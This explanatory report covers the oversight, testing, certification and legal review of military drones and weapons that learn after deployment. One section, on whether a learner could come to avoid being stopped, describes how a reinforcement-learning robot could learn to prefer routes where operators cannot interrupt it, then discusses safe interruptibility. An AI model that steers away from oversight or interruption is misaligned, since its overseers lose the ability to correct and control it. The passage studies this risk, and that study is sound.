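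The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. This is consistent with the explanation that the commanders were overloaded, since people under strain may stick to their first impression. An armed force therefore cannot fix supervision just by telling operators to be more sceptical, because a crew that distrusted every output would have avoided some of the Patriot's errors but would also have rejected correct identifications, as the Vincennes crew did.

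None of these weapons learned in the field. Supervision failed even though crews could, in principle, spend years becoming familiar with a machine that behaved the same way each day.

### When the machine changes and the supervisor does not know

An update can make what a crew have learned about a drone's mistakes out of date, even if it makes the drone more accurate. Suppose the old version raises 100 alerts and ten are false, nine of them triggered by farm trailers. The crew check every alert that might be a trailer, so one mistake gets through.

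An update then halves the errors to five. One is a trailer, and the other four are vehicles that the old version always got right. The crew check the same kinds of alert as before, so they catch the trailer and miss the other four. The new version is better on every overall measure of accuracy, but the number of wrong targets that get past the crew has risen from one to four.

The crew would adapt if they found out about the mistakes, but in war they often won't find out, because a strike can destroy the evidence. If updates arrive every night, the weaknesses may also change again before anyone notices the pattern. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that models which advise commanders may drift over time in ways that operators cannot detect. They infer this risk from how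 such models work and do not measure how often it happens.

Operators can also carry their trust in an old version over to a new one. The West Point cadets sensibly relied more on a teammate that had been extensively tested. After an update, though, the drone may be running software other than the version tested.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably reply that an operator at a console is only one source of human control. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on reasons to trust how it will perform. Schraagen similarly argues that people exercise much of their control before launch, when hundreds may help choose targets, set limits, and design and test the system. On this view, an operator with little to do during the flight may be supervising a machine that others have already tightly constrained.

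The argument works best for a machine that does not change after those people have finished their work. Learning in the field weakens it unless the limits they set still apply to the new behaviour. A boundary on a map still applies after a drone learns to fly better in wind. But if the drone's learning changes what it classifies as an artillery gun, it may attack different targets under the same instruction to attack only artillery guns.

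Schraagen expects commanders to reject weapons that change their own rules without human intervention, because nobody could predict what they would do. That may be right for weapons that retrain their target model mid-mission. Commanders may be more willing to accept a new version from a developer every few weeks, but a crew that isn't told what has changed would also struggle to predict what the weapon will do. Engineers can help by telling crews which errors have become more or less common and letting them practise with the new version before a mission. Both steps delay the rapid updates that make field learning attractive.

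### Could a learner come to avoid being stopped?

So far the weakness has been in people or their organisations. Some researchers have asked whether a machine could also learn to prefer situations in which nobody interrupts it. The machine would not need to want freedom or understand what an operator is.

A supply robot might use reinforcement learning to choose between two routes. Completing route A earns 10 points, but an operator stops half of the trips on that route, and a stopped trip earns nothing, so route A averages 5 points. Route B earns 8 points, and operators never stop the robot there. If the software treats a stop like any other outcome, it will learn to choose route B, even though route A earns more when completed.

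This may be what the operator wants, but the scores would be the same in three different cases. If route A passes a school, the stops are a sign that the robot should go another way. But the operator may have been stopping it only to let convoys pass, in which case the robot has learned to avoid route A, which nobody intended. Worse, route B may have no stops because the camera link is poor there and nobody can see what the robot is doing.

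Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learners that interruptions would not influence in this way. Roughly, they call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody were going to interrupt it. Such a learner should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, presents this as a new approach to corrigibility, or openness to correction.

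Whether a learner qualifies can depend on a small detail of how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep a value for each action, meaning the total score they expect to follow from it. Leaving out the discount that they usually apply to later rewards, they revise that value towards:

Sarsa: reward now + value of the action the robot actually takes next

Q-learning: reward now + value of the best action available next

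Suppose route A has a checkpoint halfway, where the robot can continue and earn 10 or halt and earn 0. The operator can force it to halt. Both methods learn that continuing is worth 10 and halting is worth 0, but they use those numbers differently to calculate the value of choosing route A.

| Method | Calculation for route A | Route A | Route B | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | Half the trips continue and half halt | 5 | 8 | B |
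| Q-learning | Continuing is the best action available | 10 | 8 | A |
| Modified Sarsa | Uses the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had stopped it | 10 | 8 | A |

Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning it can learn the value of one way of behaving while the robot behaves in another, so an operator can stop the robot without changing its estimate of what would be best. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the idea to ideal learners that no real computer could run, in environments where nothing happens by chance.

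The result has demanding assumptions. The learner must record the stop as a forced halt at the checkpoint. If it records only "chose route A, earned nothing", Q-learning will also value the route at 5. The robot must sometimes get through without a stop, or it will never learn that continuing earns 10. Q-learning is also guaranteed to learn the right values only in the long run, after the robot has tried every action many times in a limited set of situations that it can fully observe. A battlefield does not meet those conditions, and large neural networks do not have the same guarantee. The proof also covers only a single learner, whereas robots that learn together would be affected by one another's stops as well.

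Safe interruptibility also conflicts with the hope that learning will save labour. The Q-learning robot in this example keeps choosing route A, so the operator has to keep stopping it. If the stops are to protect a school, this wastes the operator's time and may be dangerous. By contrast, the methods tested on robot arms reduce interventions because the robot treats a takeover as a correction and changes its behaviour.

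The two aims are compatible if the system records the reason for each stop separately from the stop itself. An operator could mark the stop at the school as a correction, and engineers could then train the robot to avoid schools, including ones where nobody is watching. A stop for a passing convoy would stay in the log but out of the training data. Labeling takes the operator a few seconds at a busy moment, and some labels will be wrong.

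No fielded military system is publicly known to have learned to avoid its operators' interventions. Most of the systems in the published trials would have little opportunity to do so. FLAIR learns how a damaged robot moves and is not rewarded for finishing a mission, and a drone with a frozen recognition model cannot learn from being stopped. The concern would become practical if an armed force let machines learn from the success of whole missions and counted each stopped mission as a failure.

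Engineers' decisions can produce a milder version of this. Sirius-Fleet, for example, loosens the alarm threshold where people seldom intervene. An armed force could do something similar by choosing whichever of two software releases had fewer interventions, which may be the one that more often fails to ask for help when it should.

Designers should exclude the number of operator interventions from the score a machine trains on, and keep the stop mechanism separate from any software that learns. When interventions become rare in a particular place or on a particular task, somebody should check that operators can still see and reach the machine in those situations.

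## Why is a machine that keeps changing hard to test and certify?

An armed force that wants one operator to run ten drones needs to know how often a drone fails while nobody is watching it. Testers can find out by running the drone many times and counting the failures. But they test one version of the software, and after every update they have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

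### How many trials does a low failure rate take?

Suppose a recognition model gets through n independent trials without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

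Now suppose the developer releases a new version every week and testers give each one 500 trials. If a version passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 167. After 60 weeks the testers have run 30,000 trials, which would have been enough for a frozen model. But if results from one version don't apply to the next, only the last 500 trials count for the sixtieth version, and the testers still can't show that its failure rate is below 1 in 167, even if it is far lower.

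Missions can also serve as trials. A hundred drones flying five missions a day would complete 3,500 in a week, which could bring the bound down to about 0.09%. But a mission counts as a clean trial only if somebody would have noticed a failure, and failures are often impossible to notice after a strike.

### When does old evidence still count?

The answer depends on what changed. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the failure probability of a frozen model in a way that separates two kinds of change:

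failure probability = Σ wrong(x) × Pr(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. The term wrong(x) is 1 if the model answers x incorrectly and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use. Updating the model changes wrong(x), while a new region, season or enemy tactic changes Pr(x).

An armed force has most reason to retrain a model when conditions have changed, which is also when the old test results are least useful. Suppose a model fails only on vehicles under netting, which appear in 1 image in 10,000, so its failure probability is 0.01%. If the enemy starts using netting more widely and it appears in 1 image in 100, the failure probability rises to 1%, although the software is the same. Retraining on netted vehicles may solve the problem, but then the old trials covered neither the current model nor the current mix of images.

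Some evidence can still carry over. Engineers can run the old and new models on the same recorded images and count how often they disagree. The new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate

Analysts can count disagreements without labeling the images. If the old model passed 30,000 trials and the two models then agree on another 30,000 images, the old model's failure rate and the disagreement rate are each below 0.01%, so the new model's failure rate is below 0.02%. Confidence in the combined figure falls to 90%, because either bound could be wrong. A useful update should produce some disagreements. If there are 200, analysts can label only those images to find out which model was right. The images must resemble what the drones now encounter, and the developer must not have trained either model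 on them.

This method doesn't work well for a controller, because how a drone steers affects what it meets next. Recordings of the old controller's flights will not include the situations the new one creates, so engineers need a simulator or new flights.

Evidence about parts that the update did not change may also remain valid. Retraining a recognition model, for example, does not make the altimeter less accurate. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that good results for one component do not establish that the whole system works. For instance, if the new model takes longer to process each image, a navigation program that passed its own tests may start receiving warnings too late.

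### What do aviation certifiers expect?

Civil aviation has a detailed system for approving software, and engineers have tried to extend it to machine learning. Certifiers first classify a possible failure by the harm it could do to the aircraft and the people on board. There are five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. These correspond to assurance levels A to E, and higher levels require more rigorous development and checking.

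Pai explains that a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, is allowed at most once per thousand flight hours on average. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about 3,000 hours without a failure. Certifiers normally apply such numerical targets only to hardware, and for software they check how carefully the engineers worked. The engineers write requirements for the aircraft, derive more detailed ones for each system and component, and trace the code back to them. A reviewer can then read the code and see what each part is for.

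A trained neural network does not fit this process even if it is frozen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains why in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. A designer can require a network to recognise a runway sign, but cannot derive from that requirement what each of its thousands of numerical weights should be. Engineers also normally list the ways a component could fail and work out the effects, but they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

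Pai points out that a frozen network always gives the same response to the same input, so testers can reproduce a mistake they find, and a correct answer stays correct. Online learning removes that assurance. A drone that passed a test on Monday might fail the same test on Tuesday, and once it updates itself, it is no longer the version the certifier approved.

The operator's role also affects how much evidence a machine needs. Pai gives the example of a braking system that uses a camera to find No Entry signs at airports and warns the crew. Its failures count as minor partly because the pilot is also looking for the signs and the software only adds protection. Without a pilot, a missed sign could send the aircraft onto a road with nobody to stop it, so certifiers would have reason to assign a higher assurance level. Similarly, having an operator might help an armed force get a drone's learning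 software approved, but the force would then need a stronger safety case before it could remove the operator.

### Where do the regulators stand?

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which does not change while it operates, from learning AI, which does and so corresponds to online learning. The agency published this distinction in August 2024, according to an FAA (2024) briefing.

A developer of learned AI may collect data in service, retrain the model and release an update if each new version goes through safety assurance. Updates between missions and central releases therefore have a possible route to approval, although the FAA notes that assurance work limits how often developers can release them. For learning AI, which keeps changing in use, the FAA says it is "not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance must cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research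 problem and suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA wants developers to gain experience on low-risk aircraft first. It says level D may be enough on small drones, even for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. That would make approval much easier for a small surveillance drone than for an airliner.

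Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft, the first issue of the committee's planned standard covers only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) done before deployment, at level C or below, and excludes online learning to limit risk. At the time, the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

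The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). EASA's scale of autonomy goes up to Level 3B, full autonomy, so the first proposal does not cover the machines that would need operators least. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

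*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, by Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), applies civil certification methods to a military system, Air Sight, which recognises military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. They excluded models that keep learning in operation because these would add further complications. They placed Air Sight at level D, the second lowest, even though its output may influence tactical decisions.

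That rating makes sense for aircraft safety, because a recognition error will not make the aircraft crash. But the same error could lead a crew to attack a civilian truck, and the rating does not account for that harm. An armed force that adopted civil assurance levels unchanged could therefore apply its least demanding checks to software that helps choose targets. However, American policy requires further testing when an autonomous weapon changes, and the legal review of a weapon covers different issues from airworthiness certification.

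### Proof beyond the middle level

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) reports that researchers have so far shown machine learning to be compatible with existing aviation processes only up to level C, the middle of five levels, and only for selected uses such as recognising runway signs. Above that level, standard methods of checking are not enough.

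Their own work shows how much a frozen network can achieve when its task is unusually well defined. A collision-avoidance system can store the right advice for each combination of distances, angles and other measurements in a table. Even when heavily reduced, one such table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

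A safety net corrects those errors. Engineers run the network on every entry in the table, find the ones it gets wrong, and store the correct answers in a small second table. In flight, the system checks the second table first and uses the network only if there is no entry. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of the entries and the second table covered the rest. The combination gave the correct answer at every point checked. For one of the two simplified systems tested, it was also nearly a thousand times smaller than the full table.

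If the network learns anything new, the list of its mistakes may be out of date, and engineers must check every entry again. A computer can do this quickly for a small network on the ground, but a drone that updates several times a second would need a different method. The approach also requires a complete set of right answers, and no such set exists for every way an artillery gun might look under trees.

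### Certifying the limits

Engineers can avoid certifying each new version of a controller by certifying limits that it cannot cross. The learner may then change freely inside them. This is the purpose of run-time assurance, which works as follows:

1. **The learning controller proposes a command.** Nobody has to prove that the command is good.
2. **The monitor checks it.** Using a few trusted sensors, it calculates whether the drone could still stay within its limits after carrying out the command.
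3. **A switching rule decides who has control.** If the answer is yes, the command goes through. If it is no, a backup controller takes over.
4. **The backup makes the drone safe.** It is simple enough to verify and does something such as brake, climb or fly home.
5. **The learner gets control back later.** The drone must first be well inside its limits, or control would keep switching back and forth.

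Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. The backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, takes half a second to respond, and has a position reading accurate to 5 metres. The distance it needs is:

20² / (2 × 4) + 20 × 0.5 + 5 = 50 + 10 + 5 = 65 metres

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 65 metres from the boundary. This calculation does not depend on the learning controller's internals, so it remains valid when the controller is retrained. The certifier has to approve the monitor, the switching rule and the backup only once.

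But the calculation does depend on how hard the drone can brake. If a damaged propeller cuts its braking to 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 80 metres to stop instead of 50 and could cross the boundary by as much as 30 metres. A learning controller is most useful when the drone is damaged, which is also when the fixed assumptions behind its backup may be wrong. The designers can assume weak braking from the start, but the monitor will then interrupt many safe flights.

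Each interruption may also create work for an operator. A drone that stops at a boundary has avoided one danger, but somebody may have to decide what it should do next. If a retrained controller often flies close to its limits, the drone could be safer but need more human help.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, assessed run-time assurance for airborne AI. It still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, so run-time assurance alone has not solved the certification problem.

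### A safety filter that learns

One way to handle the damaged propeller is to let the safety mechanism learn too. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) built a filter that sits between a drone's controller and its motors. Engineers define safety as a quantity h that must stay at or above zero, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the clearance required. The filter looks for the command closest to the controller's original that keeps h from falling below zero.

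To do this, it predicts the drone's motion much as the tracked robot's controller did, by adding a learned correction to a standard model. It also uses the correction's recent errors to estimate how wrong it might be. It finds the value D that 95% of those errors fell below, with newer errors counting for more than older ones. It then treats D as the likely limit of the next error and chooses a command that would be safe even if the error were that large in the worst direction. When predictions are poor, D is large and the drone keeps well away from obstacles, but it can fly closer as predictions improve.

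The filter calculates a command 100 times a second, updates D ten times a second and retrains the correction twice a second. Pan and colleagues tested it on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

They prove that safety holds with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. The formula for D limits that choice. Each error counts ρ times as much as the one after it, with ρ less than 1, and at least 1 − ρ of the total weight goes to the next error. Nobody has seen that error yet, so the formula treats it as infinite. If α is smaller than that error's share of the weight, D is also infinite and the guarantee is useless. With ρ = 0.99, the designer cannot get more than 99% confidence. Reaching 99.9% requires ρ of at least 0.999, which spreads the weight over about ten times as many past errors and makes the filter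 slower to detect a change in the wind.

The proof also assumes that the drone's motion and the forces on it vary smoothly. A gradually strengthening wind fits this assumption, but a propeller snapping off may not. The filter solves one certification problem but creates another, because part of the safety mechanism is now what the FAA calls learning AI. D has no final value, so a certifier would have to approve the method by which it changes.

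### What can a monitor measure?

Limits work well when the drone can measure the relevant quantity without relying on the software being checked, and when it has a safe action available. Some examples show where this is possible:

| Limit | What the monitor reads | What the backup does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the search area | Position | Brakes and turns back | Jammed or false satellite signals |
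| Stay above 50 metres | Altimeter | Climbs | Damaged motors |
| Stay below a set speed | Speed sensor | Slows down | A faulty sensor |
| End the search after 30 minutes | Clock | Flies home | Too little battery left |
| Attack only lawful targets | Nothing that measures this directly | Holds fire | It does not know when to act |

For the last limit, the drone can usually hold fire as a safe action, but it lacks a reliable signal for when to do so. No sensor measures whether an object is a lawful target, because that depends on what the object is, who is using it, who is nearby and what an attack would achieve. If the monitor uses the recognition model's output to decide, it is relying on the software it is supposed to check.

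The designers could make the drone hold fire whenever the model's confidence is below 90%. This would help with images that are difficult for the model to classify, but not when it misidentifies an object with high confidence. Retraining can also change how often the model is right at 90% confidence, so a threshold that worked for the old version may let through more mistakes in the new one. Zheng and colleagues accept that testing can help set such thresholds, but stress that it does not provide a formal guarantee. They recommend that a recognition component report its uncertainty and its evidence, and indicate when it cannot identify something.

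Another kind of monitor checks whether the drone is still in conditions that its tests covered. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set the limits of those conditions from recorded data. The software scores each new situation by how close it is to recorded ones that engineers have accepted, and a low score means that the drone has left familiar conditions. In the netting example, such a monitor might detect the change in the images if it measured something that netting affects. But if a unit kept adding recent flights to the accepted data, the limits would expand, and somebody would have to approve changes to them as well as to the model.

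Monitors can still limit the harm that a bad recognition model does. A boundary keeps the drone away from a town, a time limit reduces how much the situation can change, and a rule that an operator must approve each attack keeps a person's judgement in the process. An armed force would have to relax that last rule to rely less on people for decisions.

### Approving the change procedure in advance

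Certifiers could instead approve the way a machine is allowed to change. The FAA's statement that assurance must cover the learning itself is consistent with this approach. For a drone's recognition model, an approved procedure might let a unit retrain the model on labelled images of vehicles it already recognises, but not add a new type of target. The procedure would specify the tests each new version must pass, who can reject it, and when the unit must go back to the old version. Any update that met those terms could be used without a new certificate.

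Such a procedure can be no more reliable than its tests. Suppose an armed force wants a model that fails at most once in 10,000 trials, and it requires 500 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would still pass 61% of the time. Frequent updates add to the risk. If one version in ten is unacceptable and the tests catch 95% of those, weekly updates would carry a 23% chance that at least one unacceptable version passes in a year.

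Using the same test images every week weakens the evidence further. Engineers who keep whichever version scores best will gradually select models that suit those images. The 3/n rule then no longer applies, because the trials are not a fair sample. A unit needs a supply of new labelled images that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a more complete procedure for low-risk systems. It combines automatic checks and human review into a score from 0 to 100, and significant updates may require recertification. The score is a weighted average across four parts of the work, including development and verification, so good results in one part can hide bad results in another. With equal weights, a system that scored 100 on three parts and 40 on the fourth would average 85, which counts as "strong assurance". A procedure for weapons should set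 a minimum score for each part.

Air Sight also shows why approval cannot end at deployment. Monitoring found that the system was encountering vehicles and conditions that its training data did not represent, but the experimental project had no structured way to handle updates after certification, which lowered its score.

In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a system's assurance evidence up to date as its model, data and surroundings change. After a failure, engineers would record the conditions, the system's uncertainty and the events leading up to it, then group similar failures. They could use the results to design new tests and adjust when the backup takes over. They would also keep versions of the written assumptions about each component, so that a certifier could see which ones an update had affected. Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's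 whole life among the unsolved research problems.

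## What do law and military policy require when a weapon changes after approval?

A drone certified as safe to fly could still be unlawful to use as a weapon, for example because it cannot distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's. Lawyers examine that problem in a weapons review, a state's check on whether it can lawfully use a new or modified weapon.

### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the treaty to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers buyers as well as manufacturers. The state must determine whether the protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances.

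Reviewers have traditionally checked whether a treaty bans a weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. A soldier with a rifle is responsible for choosing a lawful target, so the review of the rifle need not cover that choice. If a drone chooses the target, the review must also cover the law on attacks, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Lawyers have not agreed how well a machine must meet these requirements. Some say it must do so at least as well as a trained operator, while others would set the standard according to the harm a failure could cause.

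Article 36 is binding, but the treaty sets no procedure for reviews, and only a handful of states are known to carry them out. The United States has not joined the treaty, although its own review process is older.

A modified weapon can count as a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says the legal duty to review new weapons also covers approved weapons that are later modified. States that carry out reviews, including the United Kingdom, generally agree that a modified weapon needs another review if the change could matter legally. A new battery probably would not need a review, but a longer list of targets would.

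### When the weapon changes itself

Legal review of weapon changes works if a person decides to modify the weapon and tells the lawyers before anyone uses it. With online learning, the weapon changes during use without anyone making that decision. Suppose reviewers approve a drone that attacks self-propelled guns. During a mission, its recognition model retrains on new images and starts to classify some tracked excavators as guns. No engineer proposed the change, so no lawyer heard about it, and the drone is now using a model that the lawyers never reviewed.

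Before the drone enters service, reviewers could try to assess everything it might learn. They would have to anticipate what it could encounter (including an enemy's attempts to deceive it), how its software would respond, and whether each resulting behaviour would be lawful. They might manage this for a controller that can change only four numbers, like the one on the tracked robot, but it is probably impossible for a recognition model that can change millions.

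A weapon may need another review even if it learns to do the same task better rather than a different one. A drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle still attacks the vehicle its operators intended. But if a drone learns to hit its targets more often by firing when civilians are closer than the reviewers assumed, the risk to civilians is higher, and the state would need to review it again.

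William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that loosens limits based on the law of targeting. In practice, one update may do both, since a model could get better at recognising ambulances while getting worse at recognising tractors.

### Freezing, limiting, repeating and recording

Freezing the model before the review ensures that the military uses the version that was reviewed, although its error rate can still rise when conditions change. The developer can still release new versions, but each may need its own review, which would limit how quickly the system can learn. If soldiers can adapt a model to a new target in 24 hours, as the British government says of its ANVIL project, a ten-day legal review would take up most of the time between a new threat and a new model.

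A less restrictive approach lets the drone learn within limits that the reviewers have assessed, such as a search area or a time limit. A list of permitted targets is a weaker limit, because learning can change which objects the drone classifies as permitted targets.

Limiting the size of each change can also fail, because small changes add up. Suppose the drone may attack when its model is 90% confident, and each update lowers this threshold by one percentage point. After ten updates the threshold is 80%, although no single update looked important. Reviewers therefore need to compare each version with the last one they reviewed, not just with the one before it.

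Many lawyers favour repeating the review while the weapon is in service. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a drone that learns for a month between reviews may spend weeks attacking in ways that nobody has reviewed. Repeated reviews satisfy the duty only if each one covers both the drone's current behaviour and anything it could reasonably learn before the next, so a drone that learns more freely needs more frequent reviews.

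Reviewing these changes could also take considerable work. If a hundred drones learn separately and each review takes four hours, one round takes 400 hours, or a week's work for ten people. With fleet learning, the drones would share one model that needs only one review, but any fault the reviewers missed would affect every drone. Researchers are working on weapons that report their own changes and indicate when a review is due. These reports would have to describe changes in behaviour, because a lawyer couldn't interpret a list of altered parameters.

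Version records that help a unit roll back a bad update would also help investigators trace an attack and reviewers compare versions. But records don't prevent anything by themselves, and a one-way drone's records are lost on impact if they are stored only on board.

### Does the law require a human veto?

A person who approves each attack might catch mistakes that the reviewers missed. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, want a human legal judgement on every attack. The legal scholar Peter Margulies proposes a looser requirement, in which the weapon triggers human review in riskier places such as cities and a person can override it at any time.

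Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that both proposals could increase civilian harm. Her argument rests on Article 57 of the protocol, which imposes a binding duty to take constant care to spare civilians. If a machine could eventually assess targets better than its operators, she reasons, their interventions would make its decisions worse, and the duty of care might require preventing them from intervening. She points out that meaningful human control is an academic concept with no agreed definition and is not part of existing law.

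In her example, a weapon plans a strike that would cause ten civilian casualties, and a supervisor switches to another target that seems more clearly lawful. Her argument works only if the second strike causes more than ten casualties. The article as printed says it causes fewer, which would mean the supervisor was right to intervene.

Hua instead adopts a test from another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, under which the weapon must comply with the law to a reasonably predictable degree. If it will, nobody has to approve each attack. She adds that developers should go beyond that minimum and make compliance as likely as feasible. She also wants testers to try the weapon with different operators, since some will trust it too much and others will override good decisions that look strange.

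Testing with different operators is a sound proposal because people vary widely in how they respond to a machine's advice. The tests would have to be repeated after a major update. Her case against the veto is weaker because it depends on a machine that nobody has built. She cites AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that surpassed human players at the board game Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won each game, but a drone has no comparable way to find out whether the people it killed were civilians.

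The predictability test is also hard to apply to a weapon that keeps learning because, as Hua accepts, such weapons are unpredictable by nature. Schuller argues that only legally relevant behaviour has to be predictable. A drone could learn unexpected routes as long as it reliably held its fire outside the search area. The test then depends on limits that learning cannot change, and these are hardest to set for target recognition.

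### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive binds the department's staff, but it is policy and the department can rewrite it. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

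Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. A modified version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The comparison is with the approved weapon, so several small changes could together require a review if someone keeps track of them.

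The rules on testing cover more changes. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. The department also requires a legal review of modifications.

None of these clauses mentions a weapon that learns in use. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged the department in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* to define how senior reviews would treat retrained models. The 2023 directive only partly does so. Retraining usually changes a model's parameters but not its underlying algorithm, and the directive does not specify whether that counts as a changed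 algorithm.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some possible changes.

| Change after approval | Probable consequence under the directive |
|---|---|
| A controller adapts to a chipped propeller | Tests of how the weapon behaves in that state; no new senior review if the approval covered such adaptation |
| Engineers retrain a model to recognise the same guns under netting | Tests of the change; a new senior review only if it falls outside the approved scope |
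| Engineers add supply trucks to the targets of an autonomous weapon | Tests, a legal review and probably a new senior review |
| A drone that attacked only targets chosen by an operator gains a mode in which it chooses them | Senior review before development and before fielding, unless an exemption applies |
| One operator runs ten drones instead of three | No new senior review because of the number alone |

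A weapon that learns online is hard to fit under these rules because its changes can take effect within seconds, which leaves no time to test them. The text does not specify whether the department should refuse to field such a weapon or test the learning process in advance and treat later adjustments as part of the approved design.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it appears not to cover a scouting drone that learns to find artillery, even if the drone's crew pass the artillery's location to people who fire on it.

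The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It also notes that a department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The waiver clause does not mention the separate legal review, so that review still appears to be required.

### Has Washington changed the rules in 2026?

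The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. News coverage does not appear to mention a new version, so the 2023 rules may still be in force. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons.

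In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let operators intervene or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would help reviewers trace the effects of an update. But the bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, and the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

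The Pentagon has moved towards faster approval of defences against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that prohibits the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should complete a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

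Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense when the system is the same. When a system learns, somebody must decide whether retraining was a material change, which may require much of the safety review. Even a ten-day legal review is too slow for nightly updates, because ten newer versions could exist by the time lawyers approved the first.

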